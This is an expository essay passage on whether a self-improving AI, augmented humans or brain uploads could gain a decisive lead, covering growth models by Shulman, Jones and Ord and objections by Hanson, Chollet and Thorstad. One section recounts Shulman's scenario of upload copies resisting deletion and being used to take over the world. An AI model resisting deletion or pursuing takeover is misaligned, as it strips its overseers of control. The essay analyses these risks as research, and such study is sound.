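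One of Pearce's own examples shows how hard this would be. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn better but also seem to feel more pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same change could make a second one to dull the pain, but he admits that the interactions quickly multiply as more changes are added. He also thinks controlled trials would take decades because people live so long.

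Researchers would therefore have to do most of the testing in simulation. Software that could predict how a set of genetic changes would affect a human mind would do a large share of the research, and the loop's speed would depend more on the software than on the person. Pearce does not see this as a problem, since he expects people and AI to improve each other.

### Halting AI first

The other answer to slow maturation is to stop AI development. In 2008, Yudkowsky warned against putting off work on safe AI in the hope that augmented people would do it better. By 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they were presenting augmentation as a way forward if the world halts AI development.

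Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed more than his view of who would win. He still does not think augmented people could keep up with a self-improving AI, which is why he wants the halt. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, describes the plan in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. As he understands it, Yudkowsky hopes very intelligent people would use the halt to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for humanity.

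Benson-Tilsen makes a broader case for starting on strong amplification now. He thinks humanity lacks ideas more than anything else. Nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, how to persuade almost everyone not to build one for a hundred years, or how to cure cancer. Some of these problems also allow only one attempt, since nobody could learn from the mistake if the first powerful AI killed everyone. People have to solve such problems by thinking, and he expects greater intelligence to help with them most.

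He also thinks augmented people could remove much of the reason for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and making scientific discoveries, fewer people would want to risk building a machine to do it. On this argument, augmented people wouldn't have to outpace a self-improving AI, because a society with enough of them might choose not to build one.

Critics say that the world needs wisdom and good values more than cleverness. Benson-Tilsen partly agrees, but replies that judgement is itself a difficult intellectual task and that even values depend on understanding. His answer would be more convincing with evidence that wisdom rises with IQ. There is also disagreement about whether augmentation would make a catastrophe more or less likely, since some augmented people might work on AI.

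People of ordinary ability would also have to negotiate and enforce the halt, and keep it going for at least twenty years or so before the first augmented researchers could contribute. Benson-Tilsen himself says that stopping AI development for a century looks very hard and would take brainpower. A shorter halt might be enough at first, if the first augmented people then found better ways to extend it.

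### A person run as software

An upload would begin with the knowledge and skills of the adult whose brain was scanned, so it would not need a childhood. If some of the people scanned were experts in uploading, their uploads could work on improving uploads, and augmentation would become recursive in the same sense as a seed AI's self-improvement.

Shulman developed this idea during a blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson expected the first successful project to start selling uploads as workers once they cost less than the people they replaced. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman pointed out that the project could then also replace its own engineers. It could run a copy of an engineer at high speed until the copy had mastered an unfamiliar subject, then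 duplicate it many times. Computing hardware, rather than the supply of experts, would limit further progress.

He described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design of uploads. The hardware, *h*, stays fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

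ds/dt = h × e(s).

More knowledge makes the software more efficient, so the same hardware can run more emulated researchers, who add to knowledge faster. Suppose a project has accumulated 5,000 researcher-years of work and has 1,000 emulated researchers running. If efficiency doubles whenever knowledge doubles, both will double every three and a half years. Ten times as much hardware would cut the doubling time to about four months.

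With diminishing returns, by contrast, progress slows. If each doubling of efficiency needs ten times as much total knowledge as the last, each will take five times as long. Extra hardware speeds up every doubling but doesn't change this ratio, so even a thousandfold increase in hardware would allow only about four more doublings in the same time.

Shulman wrote that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". In his equation, though, more hardware only speeds up the existing course of progress. It can make already accelerating progress extremely fast, but it can't make slowing progress accelerate. His case for an explosion therefore depends on returns not falling too steeply. He argued that this was likely because a few thousand people of mixed ability would still have been making good progress when the uploads took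 over, and a government could then supply enough hardware for many millions of expert copies.

Hanson objected that profits from uploads would give the leading project no special ability to make better ones, since anyone with money can pay for research. Shulman replied that the leader would get far more research for its money, because it could rent computers and run cheap expert uploads on them while its rivals were still hiring people. James Miller, another economist, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. The loan could pay for the work of catching up, though it would not give the rival the leader's design.

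Miller also thought the first upload might need billions of dollars' worth of rented hardware and still think at a tenth of human speed. Shulman's argument applies only once uploads have become cheap, and competitors would have time to respond before then.

If one project did pull ahead, the lead would belong to whoever controlled the copies, and perhaps to the few people it had scanned. Everyone else could be as far behind them as they would be behind an AI. In a second post in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, whose owner plans to delete them because a new programming language has made their skills obsolete. He doubted they would accept deletion without resisting. If the owner could make them obey even then, it could use an equally obedient population to take over the world. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation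 and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would have the common purpose that Bostrom counted among the advantages of software.

### How much science an upload needs

Yudkowsky's objection to uploads was that anyone who knew enough to upgrade one could already have built an AI. Bostrom's account of the technology suggests that making an upload requires less theory than this, because researchers would have to know what the parts of a brain do but not how they produce thought together. A laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with electron microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections through the images and combine the resulting map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would then run the combined model.

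How much theory a laboratory needs depends on its equipment. With excellent scanners and abundant computing power, it could copy a great deal of detail without knowing which details matter, but with worse equipment it would have to know what it could leave out. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, notes that specialists disagree about which is more likely. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom describe a first upload that requires little understanding of the mind, while the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth describes one that draws heavily on such understanding.

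Sandberg and Bostrom's view answers only part of Yudkowsky's objection. Running an upload faster or making more copies of it requires no theory of intelligence. Much of the work on efficiency doesn't require one either, since engineers could simplify the software by trial and error and check that the upload stayed sane, as Hanson expected them to. Shulman's loop needs little more than these improvements. But improving the quality of the upload's thinking would probably require the understanding that Yudkowsky had in mind.

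He may still be right about which comes first. Bostrom conceded that the first uploads would probably be imperfect. He also thought that work on uploading might produce an AI based on some of the brain's principles before anyone completed a full upload. In that case, a machine would take the lead, even though the research was meant to put people ahead.

### Joining people to AI

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge rather than compete. In a 1999 book, he predicted that computers would communicate with the brain through direct neural pathways by 2029, and that people and computers would have merged by 2099. He thinks any species that invents technology will merge with it fairly soon afterwards, if it survives. Pearce similarly expects implanted chips to give people the results of specialised AI on demand, so that every advance in AI also improves human ability.

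Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has made the same case in terms of bandwidth. He argues that a person with a phone is already partly a machine, but that thumbs send information to the phone very slowly. In his view, a fast enough link would let people think together with an AI instead of typing instructions to it. Neuralink describes its mission as restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and unlocking human potential tomorrow. Its early implants serve the first aim by letting people with paralysis control a computer by thought, which can transform a patient's life but restores an ability most people already have.

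Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence. Surgery carries serious health risks, and it would be hard to build an implant that delivers information faster than the eyes and ears already do. He thought the real limit was probably how fast the brain can process what it receives. One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Musk has a stronger point about output, since most people read much faster than they type. But a faster connection would not help people work out what to say, which often takes longer than saying it.

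When a person and an AI work as one system, the person could become the bottleneck. Suppose a task takes them ten hours, nine for the AI's part and one for the person's judgement. Even if the AI's part took no time, the task would still take an hour, so the pair could never become more than ten times faster. A rival AI that could make the judgements itself would not have this limit.

One member of the reading group replied that AI has large weaknesses, so a person and an AI together are more intelligent than the AI alone, and that such a team has no upper limit. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Both can be right for a while, because the person is valuable as long as the AI is bad at something the person does well. But a self-improving AI would have fewer and fewer such weaknesses. People could still choose the goals and leave the thinking to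 the AI, much as shareholders own a company they could not run. They would not keep pace with the AI intellectually, and they would stay in charge only as long as it did what they wanted.

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart tried an early version of the loop with ordinary tools. In 1962, he proposed that a team use computers to build better tools for its own work, then use those tools to build better ones. In 1968, his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson, who tells the story in the debate, notes that the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He concludes that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

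Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson treated a computer mouse as comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, so Yudkowsky did not think the engineers' failure to take a decisive lead was evidence about minds that can change themselves. The same reasoning counts against connecting people to AI, at least while the connection only passes messages. An AI that discovered a better way to think could install it in itself, but a person could not pick up an improved cortical algorithm "off the shelf". Yudkowsky argued that any technology capable of installing one in a living brain could build a much better brain from scratch with the same resources. Pearce answers that human biology will become increasingly synthetic, so people will gradually change into something new instead of being replaced. By then, it might be hard to tell which parts of the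 mind that kept pace were still human.

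## The view that neither gets a decisive lead

Hanson doubts that any one project, using machines or augmented people, could improve much faster than the rest of the world. In the 2008 debate, he argued that progress comes from a huge number of small innovations by many people who trade and copy each other's ideas. A project that cut itself off would miss the world's improvements, while one that stayed connected would pass on many of its own. Later critics added that even a brilliant mind achieves little alone, and that research gets harder as it goes on.

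### Many small innovations

Hanson starts from tools that help improve other tools. Better lathes make better engines, and better engines can drive better lathes. When such a loop is short and strong, everything in it improves quickly for a while. In his debate posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson estimates that at most three of these "storms" in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

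He then imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to start such a storm in private. It would keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. The potential gain is so large that an investor might back the company on a tiny chance of success. Hanson asks what evidence would show that the company had even a tiny chance.

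Hanson lists things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if one win makes the next easier. It tends to be smaller if competitors need each other's products, follow the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not get nearly so far ahead. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information had started to leak more easily.

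UberTool also has the problem of being small compared with the rest of the world. Suppose 100,000 equally good researchers work in a field, and one project employs 1,000 of them. If new tools double the project's output, its share of the field's progress rises from 1% to about 2%. To match everyone else combined, its researchers would have to become 99 times as productive while everyone else's productivity stayed the same. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson said he could not see what would give a small project such a large advantage. He thinks of intelligence as skill at many different mental tasks, which depends on many specialised parts, so there is no single place to improve it.

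In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that progress comes in small pieces. He bases this on his reading of the research on innovation and his observation that citations are not concentrated in a few giant advances in any academic field. But citations measure the attention papers receive, and a long series of ordinary papers could still produce a machine that suddenly became able to do a researcher's job.

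Hanson argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that three things are each quite rare: very large single advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each happened independently one time in ten, all three would coincide one time in a thousand. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that the first two go together, since an AI able to improve itself would also progress quickly. That seems right, so the strongest part of Hanson's case is the rarity of lasting secrecy.

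Yudkowsky thought AI projects' designs would have too little in common for them to trade improvements freely. He was too pessimistic, because the leading laboratories now use broadly similar neural networks, and a method that works for one often works for another. But he was right that nobody could install an AI's improvements in a human brain, so the spread of innovations could keep several AIs level with one another while leaving people behind.

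Yudkowsky also pointed out that copying takes time, which matters more if the leader thinks quickly. He imagined rival groups of uploads running 10,000 times as fast as a person, with one group getting an improvement fifty minutes before the others. Those fifty minutes would give it almost a year of work, in which it might find the next improvement.

Hanson replied that even fast thinkers would depend on everyone else for parts, materials and knowledge. He had already described, in a 1999 essay, a bias among futurists towards imagining self-sufficient colonies, factories and machines, when real economies have become steadily more interdependent. Yudkowsky thinks advanced nanotechnology could reverse this trend by letting one group make almost everything it needs. If he is right, suppliers and customers would no longer hold the leader back, but the leader would have to develop the nanotechnology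 first.

### Engelbart's team

Hanson's best real example of an UberTool is the programme that Engelbart ran in the 1960s. The mouse is its most famous product, but Engelbart wanted to make people better at solving complex problems in general. In a passage from his 1962 paper quoted by Nielsen (2015), he rejects "isolated clever tricks" and describes "a way of life" in which hunches and trial and error work alongside powerful concepts and electronic aids. He expected computers to help people at every step of their work, and he expected people to train to use them well.

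Engelbart's plan was recursive from the start. He distinguished between doing a job, improving how one does it, and improving the process of improvement, and he expected the greatest gains from the last. His team's 1968 demonstration impressed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, but funding cuts broke up the team a few years later.

Hanson considers Engelbart's project a nearly ideal test. Engelbart saw early on that computers were especially good at improving one another, he knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and he had a skilled team for many years. He never suggested that the team might take over the world, but he thought it could go far. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have got the team much further, since it would still have lacked a large community to supply the many small insights it needed.

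Yudkowsky gives a numerical example to illustrate his objection that the engineers' brains stayed the same. Suppose a writer expects a word processor to make her 20% more productive, but has overestimated tenfold how much of her work is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is 2%, because most of her work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the machine doesn't help with. Only the part of the gain that helps to design the next tool can feed back into the loop.

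Self-improvement can level off quickly even after a real gain of 20%. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and whose makers run it on itself. The first round makes it 20% faster. Because it then gets more done in the same time, the second round brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total never exceeds 25%. Engelbart's team was also limited because most of its technology came from outside. If a team makes 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% increase in its productivity adds only 0.5% to that progress.

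Yudkowsky suggested that things would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. Hanson objected, asking whether an office worker with modern computers was really only slightly more productive than one in 1950, and why "recursive" should apply only to changes in the mind's design. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant because it does not produce better tools for producing tools.

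The case supports Hanson's points that a team can have the right idea years before anyone else and still not pull ahead of the world, and that its best inventions can end up making everyone more productive. It doesn't show that the spread of innovations stopped the team. Losing its funding can't have helped, and Engelbart was not trying to keep his inventions secret. Hanson and Yudkowsky would both have predicted the failure, so it doesn't help decide which of them is right about machines that redesign themselves.

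Engelbart's case is more informative about augmented people, at least where augmentation means giving ordinary brains better tools. He made a serious attempt at this, and the loop did not take off. It is much less informative about people whose brains have changed, because they could bring greater ability to the hidden part of the work that his tools did not reach.

Yudkowsky's explanation also has to account for Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules it used for writing new rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a person. But each round of changes led to fewer useful changes in the next, even though Lenat stepped in to remove bad rules, and eventually he could get no further with it. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of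 the bad options. A seed AI would therefore need to be good at choosing changes to its own methods, as well as able to make them.

### A mind and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He mainly argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping, much as speeding up a conveyor belt does little to raise a factory's output. Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

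Chollet supports this partly with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that each mind specialises in the problems it faces.

Yudkowsky replies with a rule for predicting coin flips when the coin may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

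(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, that is five in six. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, neither this rule nor any other would beat guessing. But real coins may be biased, and the rule can learn any bias toward heads or tails. A person is more general still, because she can notice that a sequence keeps repeating "heads, tails, tails", while the rule would learn only that about a third of the flips are heads. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, but our world has patterns.

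That answers the argument from the theorem, but a mind still needs something to learn from. Chollet points to children who grew up without human contact and never acquired language. He also points to a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. Yudkowsky replies that children evolved to expect other people around them, so these cases don't show how much experience a differently designed mind would need. The gifted prehistoric person is also a poor model for a new AI, because its makers can give it much of what civilisation has written down.

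Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero. After three days of playing against itself, the program surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. But the rules of Go are the whole environment, so a computer can play millions of games without testing anything in the physical world. Finding out whether a drug works requires waiting for a trial. Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He guesses that AI researchers with brains a thousand times faster, but no new physical experiments, might make progress only fifty times as fast.

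Chollet also argues that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky answers that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so his life can't show what such a brain could do. This answer works well for machines but poorly for augmented people, at least at first. Someone slightly beyond the best existing mind would resemble the geniuses in Chollet's argument, and would probably have a distinguished career rather than take over the world. Thousands of such people working together might do much more, but there is no historical example.

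Finally, Chollet argues that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that one superhuman AI would be no better able than one person to design its successor. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, guided by four masters. The game shows how badly people pool their thinking. But the number of people should matter more in research than in chess, because research divides into tasks that different people can do at the same time, while each turn in chess calls for a single best move.

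### Harder and harder research

Chollet says that civilisation has long been improving itself, yet its science has advanced steadily, without accelerating. He says physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to find inside a single machine.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that research gets harder as the easier problems are solved. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Part of the decline comes from the difficulty of keeping up with a growing body of knowledge,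 which Thorstad grants would be easier for machines than for people. He attributes the rest to the remaining problems being harder, which would slow machines too.

He adds that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, as human judgement could when a person works with an AI. A machine working alone might design a better chip in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to mine the materials, build the factory and supply the power.

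Thorstad also argues against the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers called the crucial assumption of the explosion argument. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in ability seemed to determine whether someone could design a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so we can't conclude from it that the same will hold after many rounds of improvement.

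Another of his arguments is weaker. He cites a study that found exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains at chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. For the games, that result depends on the scale. Every 400 points of Elo rating multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had warned that whether there is an explosion can depend on the choice of measure.

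Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but a decisive lead might require much less. However, diminishing returns also help whoever is behind in the race. Suppose a leader and an equally productive rival must go through the same series of improvements, and the rival starts a year late. If the steps take one, two, four and eight years, the leader finishes the fourth step after fifteen years and the rival after sixteen. For most of the leader's fourth step, both have completed three. If the first step still takes one year but each later step takes half as long as the one before, the leader finishes its fourth in under two years, before the rival has finished its first.

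### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a brief objection on Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

His first reason was that clever creatures show no tendency to make themselves cleverer. Adults with high IQs don't usually get smarter, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. Readers replied that people have no effective way to alter their brains, whereas a machine could change its own code. The reply is fair, but Eurisko showed that a program can have access to its own code without knowing what to change.

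Caplan's second reason was that self-reinforcing processes level off. Thorstad gives a good example, population growth, which had been accelerating for centuries by 1960. That year, a well-known model predicted that the number of people would become infinite in 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and growth is slowing. One of Caplan's readers accepted that self-improvement must stop somewhere, but saw no reason why it should stop at a level that people would find reasonable. Caplan's argument doesn't show where it would stop.

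The objections do not apply equally to machines and augmented people. Uploads belong mostly with the machines, since they too can run fast and copy themselves.

| Premise | Self-improving AI | Augmented people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress needs many contributors (Hanson) | Applies until AI can do most of the contributors' work | Applies fully, since the first group would be small |
| Rivals copy innovations (Hanson) | Applies to methods that leak, less to those a laboratory keeps secret | Applies to their discoveries, but rivals can't copy genes into adults |
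| A mind needs a culture and experience (Chollet) | Applies, though an AI can absorb written knowledge quickly | Applies as it does to everyone, including years of education |
| Exceptional minds do not gain exceptional power (Chollet) | Weak evidence, because an AI could differ from people far more than people differ from one another | Good evidence for small steps beyond the human range |
| Ideas get harder to find (Thorstad) | Applies | Applies |
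| Clever minds do not make themselves cleverer (Caplan) | Applies until an AI can choose good changes to itself | Applies until someone develops a safe and effective method |

### Copies and research labour

Hanson and Chollet both rely on a single mind or small team being outnumbered, but an AI that can do a researcher's job need not be, because it can be copied. In the earlier example, a project with 1,000 researchers faced 99,000 outside. With 98,000 copies of such an AI, its workforce would be as large as those of all its rivals combined. The copies could specialise in different subjects and share what they found without waiting for publication. Their main weakness would be that minds with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

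But rivals can make copies too, if they have an AI that is nearly as good. Suppose five firms own equal numbers of computers, and the leader's AI does twice as much research per computer as any of the others. The leader does a third of all the research. To match the other four firms combined, its AI would have to be four times as productive as each of theirs. Copying therefore answers the objection about numbers, but whether anyone gets a decisive lead still depends on who owns the computers and how long the leader can keep its design to itself.

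More research labour can also make up for falling research productivity. Thorstad's own examples include Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, but the doublings continued because firms put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad says in a footnote that diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, so the argument does not settle how fast that amount can grow.

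He considers growth on that scale unsustainable, and he is probably right about human researchers. An eighteenfold fall in 43 years means that effort has to rise by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years, to keep the pace of progress constant. An AI workforce could grow that fast as long as its owners could keep adding computers or making the software more efficient. Augmented people could not grow that fast by having children, because a child born today would still be at school when the first doubling was due.

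## How fast improvement feeds on itself

A more capable AI can do more research, but the remaining research is harder. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is, even when AI does all the work. Economists compare the two effects using equations for growth that feeds on itself. The same equations apply to people who improve people, but each round of improvement takes much longer.

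### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with an equation that many recent models of self-improving AI have in common:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here *A* measures ability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* matters most because it determines how much the pace depends on the ability reached so far.

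- If *r* is 0, ability makes no difference to the pace, and *A* rises in a straight line. If *r* is below 0, *A* rises more and more slowly.
- If *r* is between 0 and 1, doubling *A* makes progress faster, but less than twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last.
- If *r* is exactly 1, doubling *A* doubles the pace. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.
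- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

An invented example shows how much the exponent matters. Ability starts at 1 in each case and at first rises by 0.1 a year.

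| Exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| *r* = 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| *r* = 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

The times in the last row add up to ten years, at which point ability in the model is infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects this to happen to a real AI. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before then, as exponential growth describes an animal population well until overcrowding sets in. The equation could still fit over a very wide range of ability.

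Shulman's model of uploads used a version of the same equation. In it, *r* was 1 if the uploads' efficiency doubled whenever knowledge doubled, and about 0.3 if each doubling of efficiency needed ten times as much knowledge.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models get their value of *r* from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is

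dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

In Jones's theory, *A* is the level of technology. Economists who apply it to AI usually let *A* stand for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling *A* lets the same computers do twice as much work. The other symbols are:

- *L*, the number of researchers;
- δ (delta), the productivity of each researcher;
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1 and measures how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work;
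- β (beta), which is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress can't even stay exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of human technology to exponential population growth.

AI researchers can multiply faster than a population. Their number depends on how many computers there are and how efficiently the software uses them, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

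dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With *C* held constant, this is the first equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.7, so that doubling the number of researchers produces about 62% more progress, and β is 0.5. Then *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 15%. If β is instead 0.9, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the percentage growth rate by about 13%.

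Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder concerns β, while the reply that AI can supply any number of researchers depends on λ. Discovering a better method of augmentation also raises the quality of future researchers, but the method adds nothing to *L* until those researchers start work.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because *A* measures how many AI researchers the computers can run, and their quality stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But nobody has a satisfactory equation for growth in intelligence, partly because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence.

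### Loops come in steps

Both equations treat progress as smooth, but AI research happens in rounds. A laboratory trains a model, uses it for research, and gets much of the benefit only when the next model is ready. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, each round of feedback takes about a tenth of a second, and the volume rises in steps. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but a step in AI research may take months or years.

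The length of a step is the generation time, a term Ord borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If *r* = 2 and ability starts at 1 and rises at first by 1 per generation, ability in the smooth equation becomes infinite after one generation. If the improvement comes in steps, each generation adds the square of the ability reached so far, so ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth generation. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite at every step. If each generation takes six months, ability passes three million after two and a half years, whereas in the smooth equation it becomes infinite after six months.

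Steps of a fixed length can never produce an asymptote, because only a finite number of them fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The steps have to get shorter. Ord proves a theorem about how much shorter, which has two conditions:

1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many steps happen before some date.
2. The gains must add up to infinity, so that ability eventually passes every level.

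Growth reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if both conditions hold. If the first fails, only finitely many steps happen before any given date. If the second fails, ability never passes a fixed level, however many steps there are.

If the generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies ability by an astronomical factor. If the times shrink very slightly faster, with the *n*th generation taking 1/*n*^1.01 years, they add up to about 101 years. There is then an asymptote even if the gains shrink from 1 to ½ to ⅓ and so on, because those gains still add up to infinity.

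The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. AIs work as researchers and design faster computers, which they then run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. In reality, the time needed to manufacture the chips would delay the loop.

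### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. A better method of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. But a loop that short affects only a small part of the system, and it soon runs out of improvements if the rest stays the same.

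If there is a shortest possible generation time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

1. People do nearly all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens.

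The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. It might come from silicon chips, from neural networks as a method, or from a lack of training data on some subjects. Ord adds that improvement could stall earlier because of a flaw in the AI that began it.

Growth in the second phase could be dramatic without leading to a singularity. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the simple equation with *r* above 1 would suggest that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would still be finite at every date. The same can happen when growth is smooth. Suppose there are *A* AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = kA log A, so log A grows exponentially, but A remains finite at every date.

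The change could be dangerous even without an asymptote. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

Ord's theorem also answers part of Chalmers's worry that an explosion on one scale may disappear on another. Changing the scale can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but it mostly doesn't change whether growth reaches infinity by a certain date, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. The exception is a scale on which infinity means something ordinary. For example, if an AI's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, it has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord thinks this applies to the time horizon, a popular measure from the research group METR based on how long a person takes to do the tasks an AI can complete.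 An AI with an infinite time horizon might still be poor at learning from a few examples.

### A worked comparison

Generation time matters at least as much when comparing machines with people. Suppose, for illustration, that every loop raises ability by 10% and that an AI loop takes six months. A loop for augmenting adults takes five years to design, test and apply the techniques. A loop for embryos takes 25 years, because the children have to grow up before they can improve the method.

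| | AI, six months | Adult techniques, five years | Human generation, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in 10 years | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Ability after 10 years | 6.7 times | 1.21 times | No change |
| Loops in 25 years | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Ability after 25 years | 117 times | 1.61 times | 1.10 times |

To match the AI, an adult technique would have to raise ability by about 159% in each loop. A human generation could not match it within ten years at any gain, and to match it over 25 years would have to multiply ability by 117 in one step. If the augmented adults gained 10% per loop, they would pull ahead only if the AI gained less than about 1% per loop, because twenty loops of just under 1% produce the same total gain as two loops of 10%.

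The AI's gains might also start at 10% and then shrink. If each gain were half the previous one, the AI would level off at about 1.21 times its original ability, almost exactly where the adults would be after ten years. Their third loop would take them to 1.33, ahead of the AI. Eurisko's progress faded in roughly this way.

The table shows how much each side multiplies its own starting ability, so it doesn't show who is ahead. An AI that began at a tenth of the adults' level on some common scale and improved by 10% a loop would take 13 and a half years to pass them.

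Laboratory selection is a partial exception. Six rounds that each raised ability by 10% would multiply it by about 1.77 in three years, but the children would still have to grow up before anyone benefited. Good software could shorten the design of a new technique for adults much more than it could shorten the trial. In Ord's terms, people have a long minimum generation time, most of it spent waiting for bodies to respond or grow.

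### Small groups in a large field

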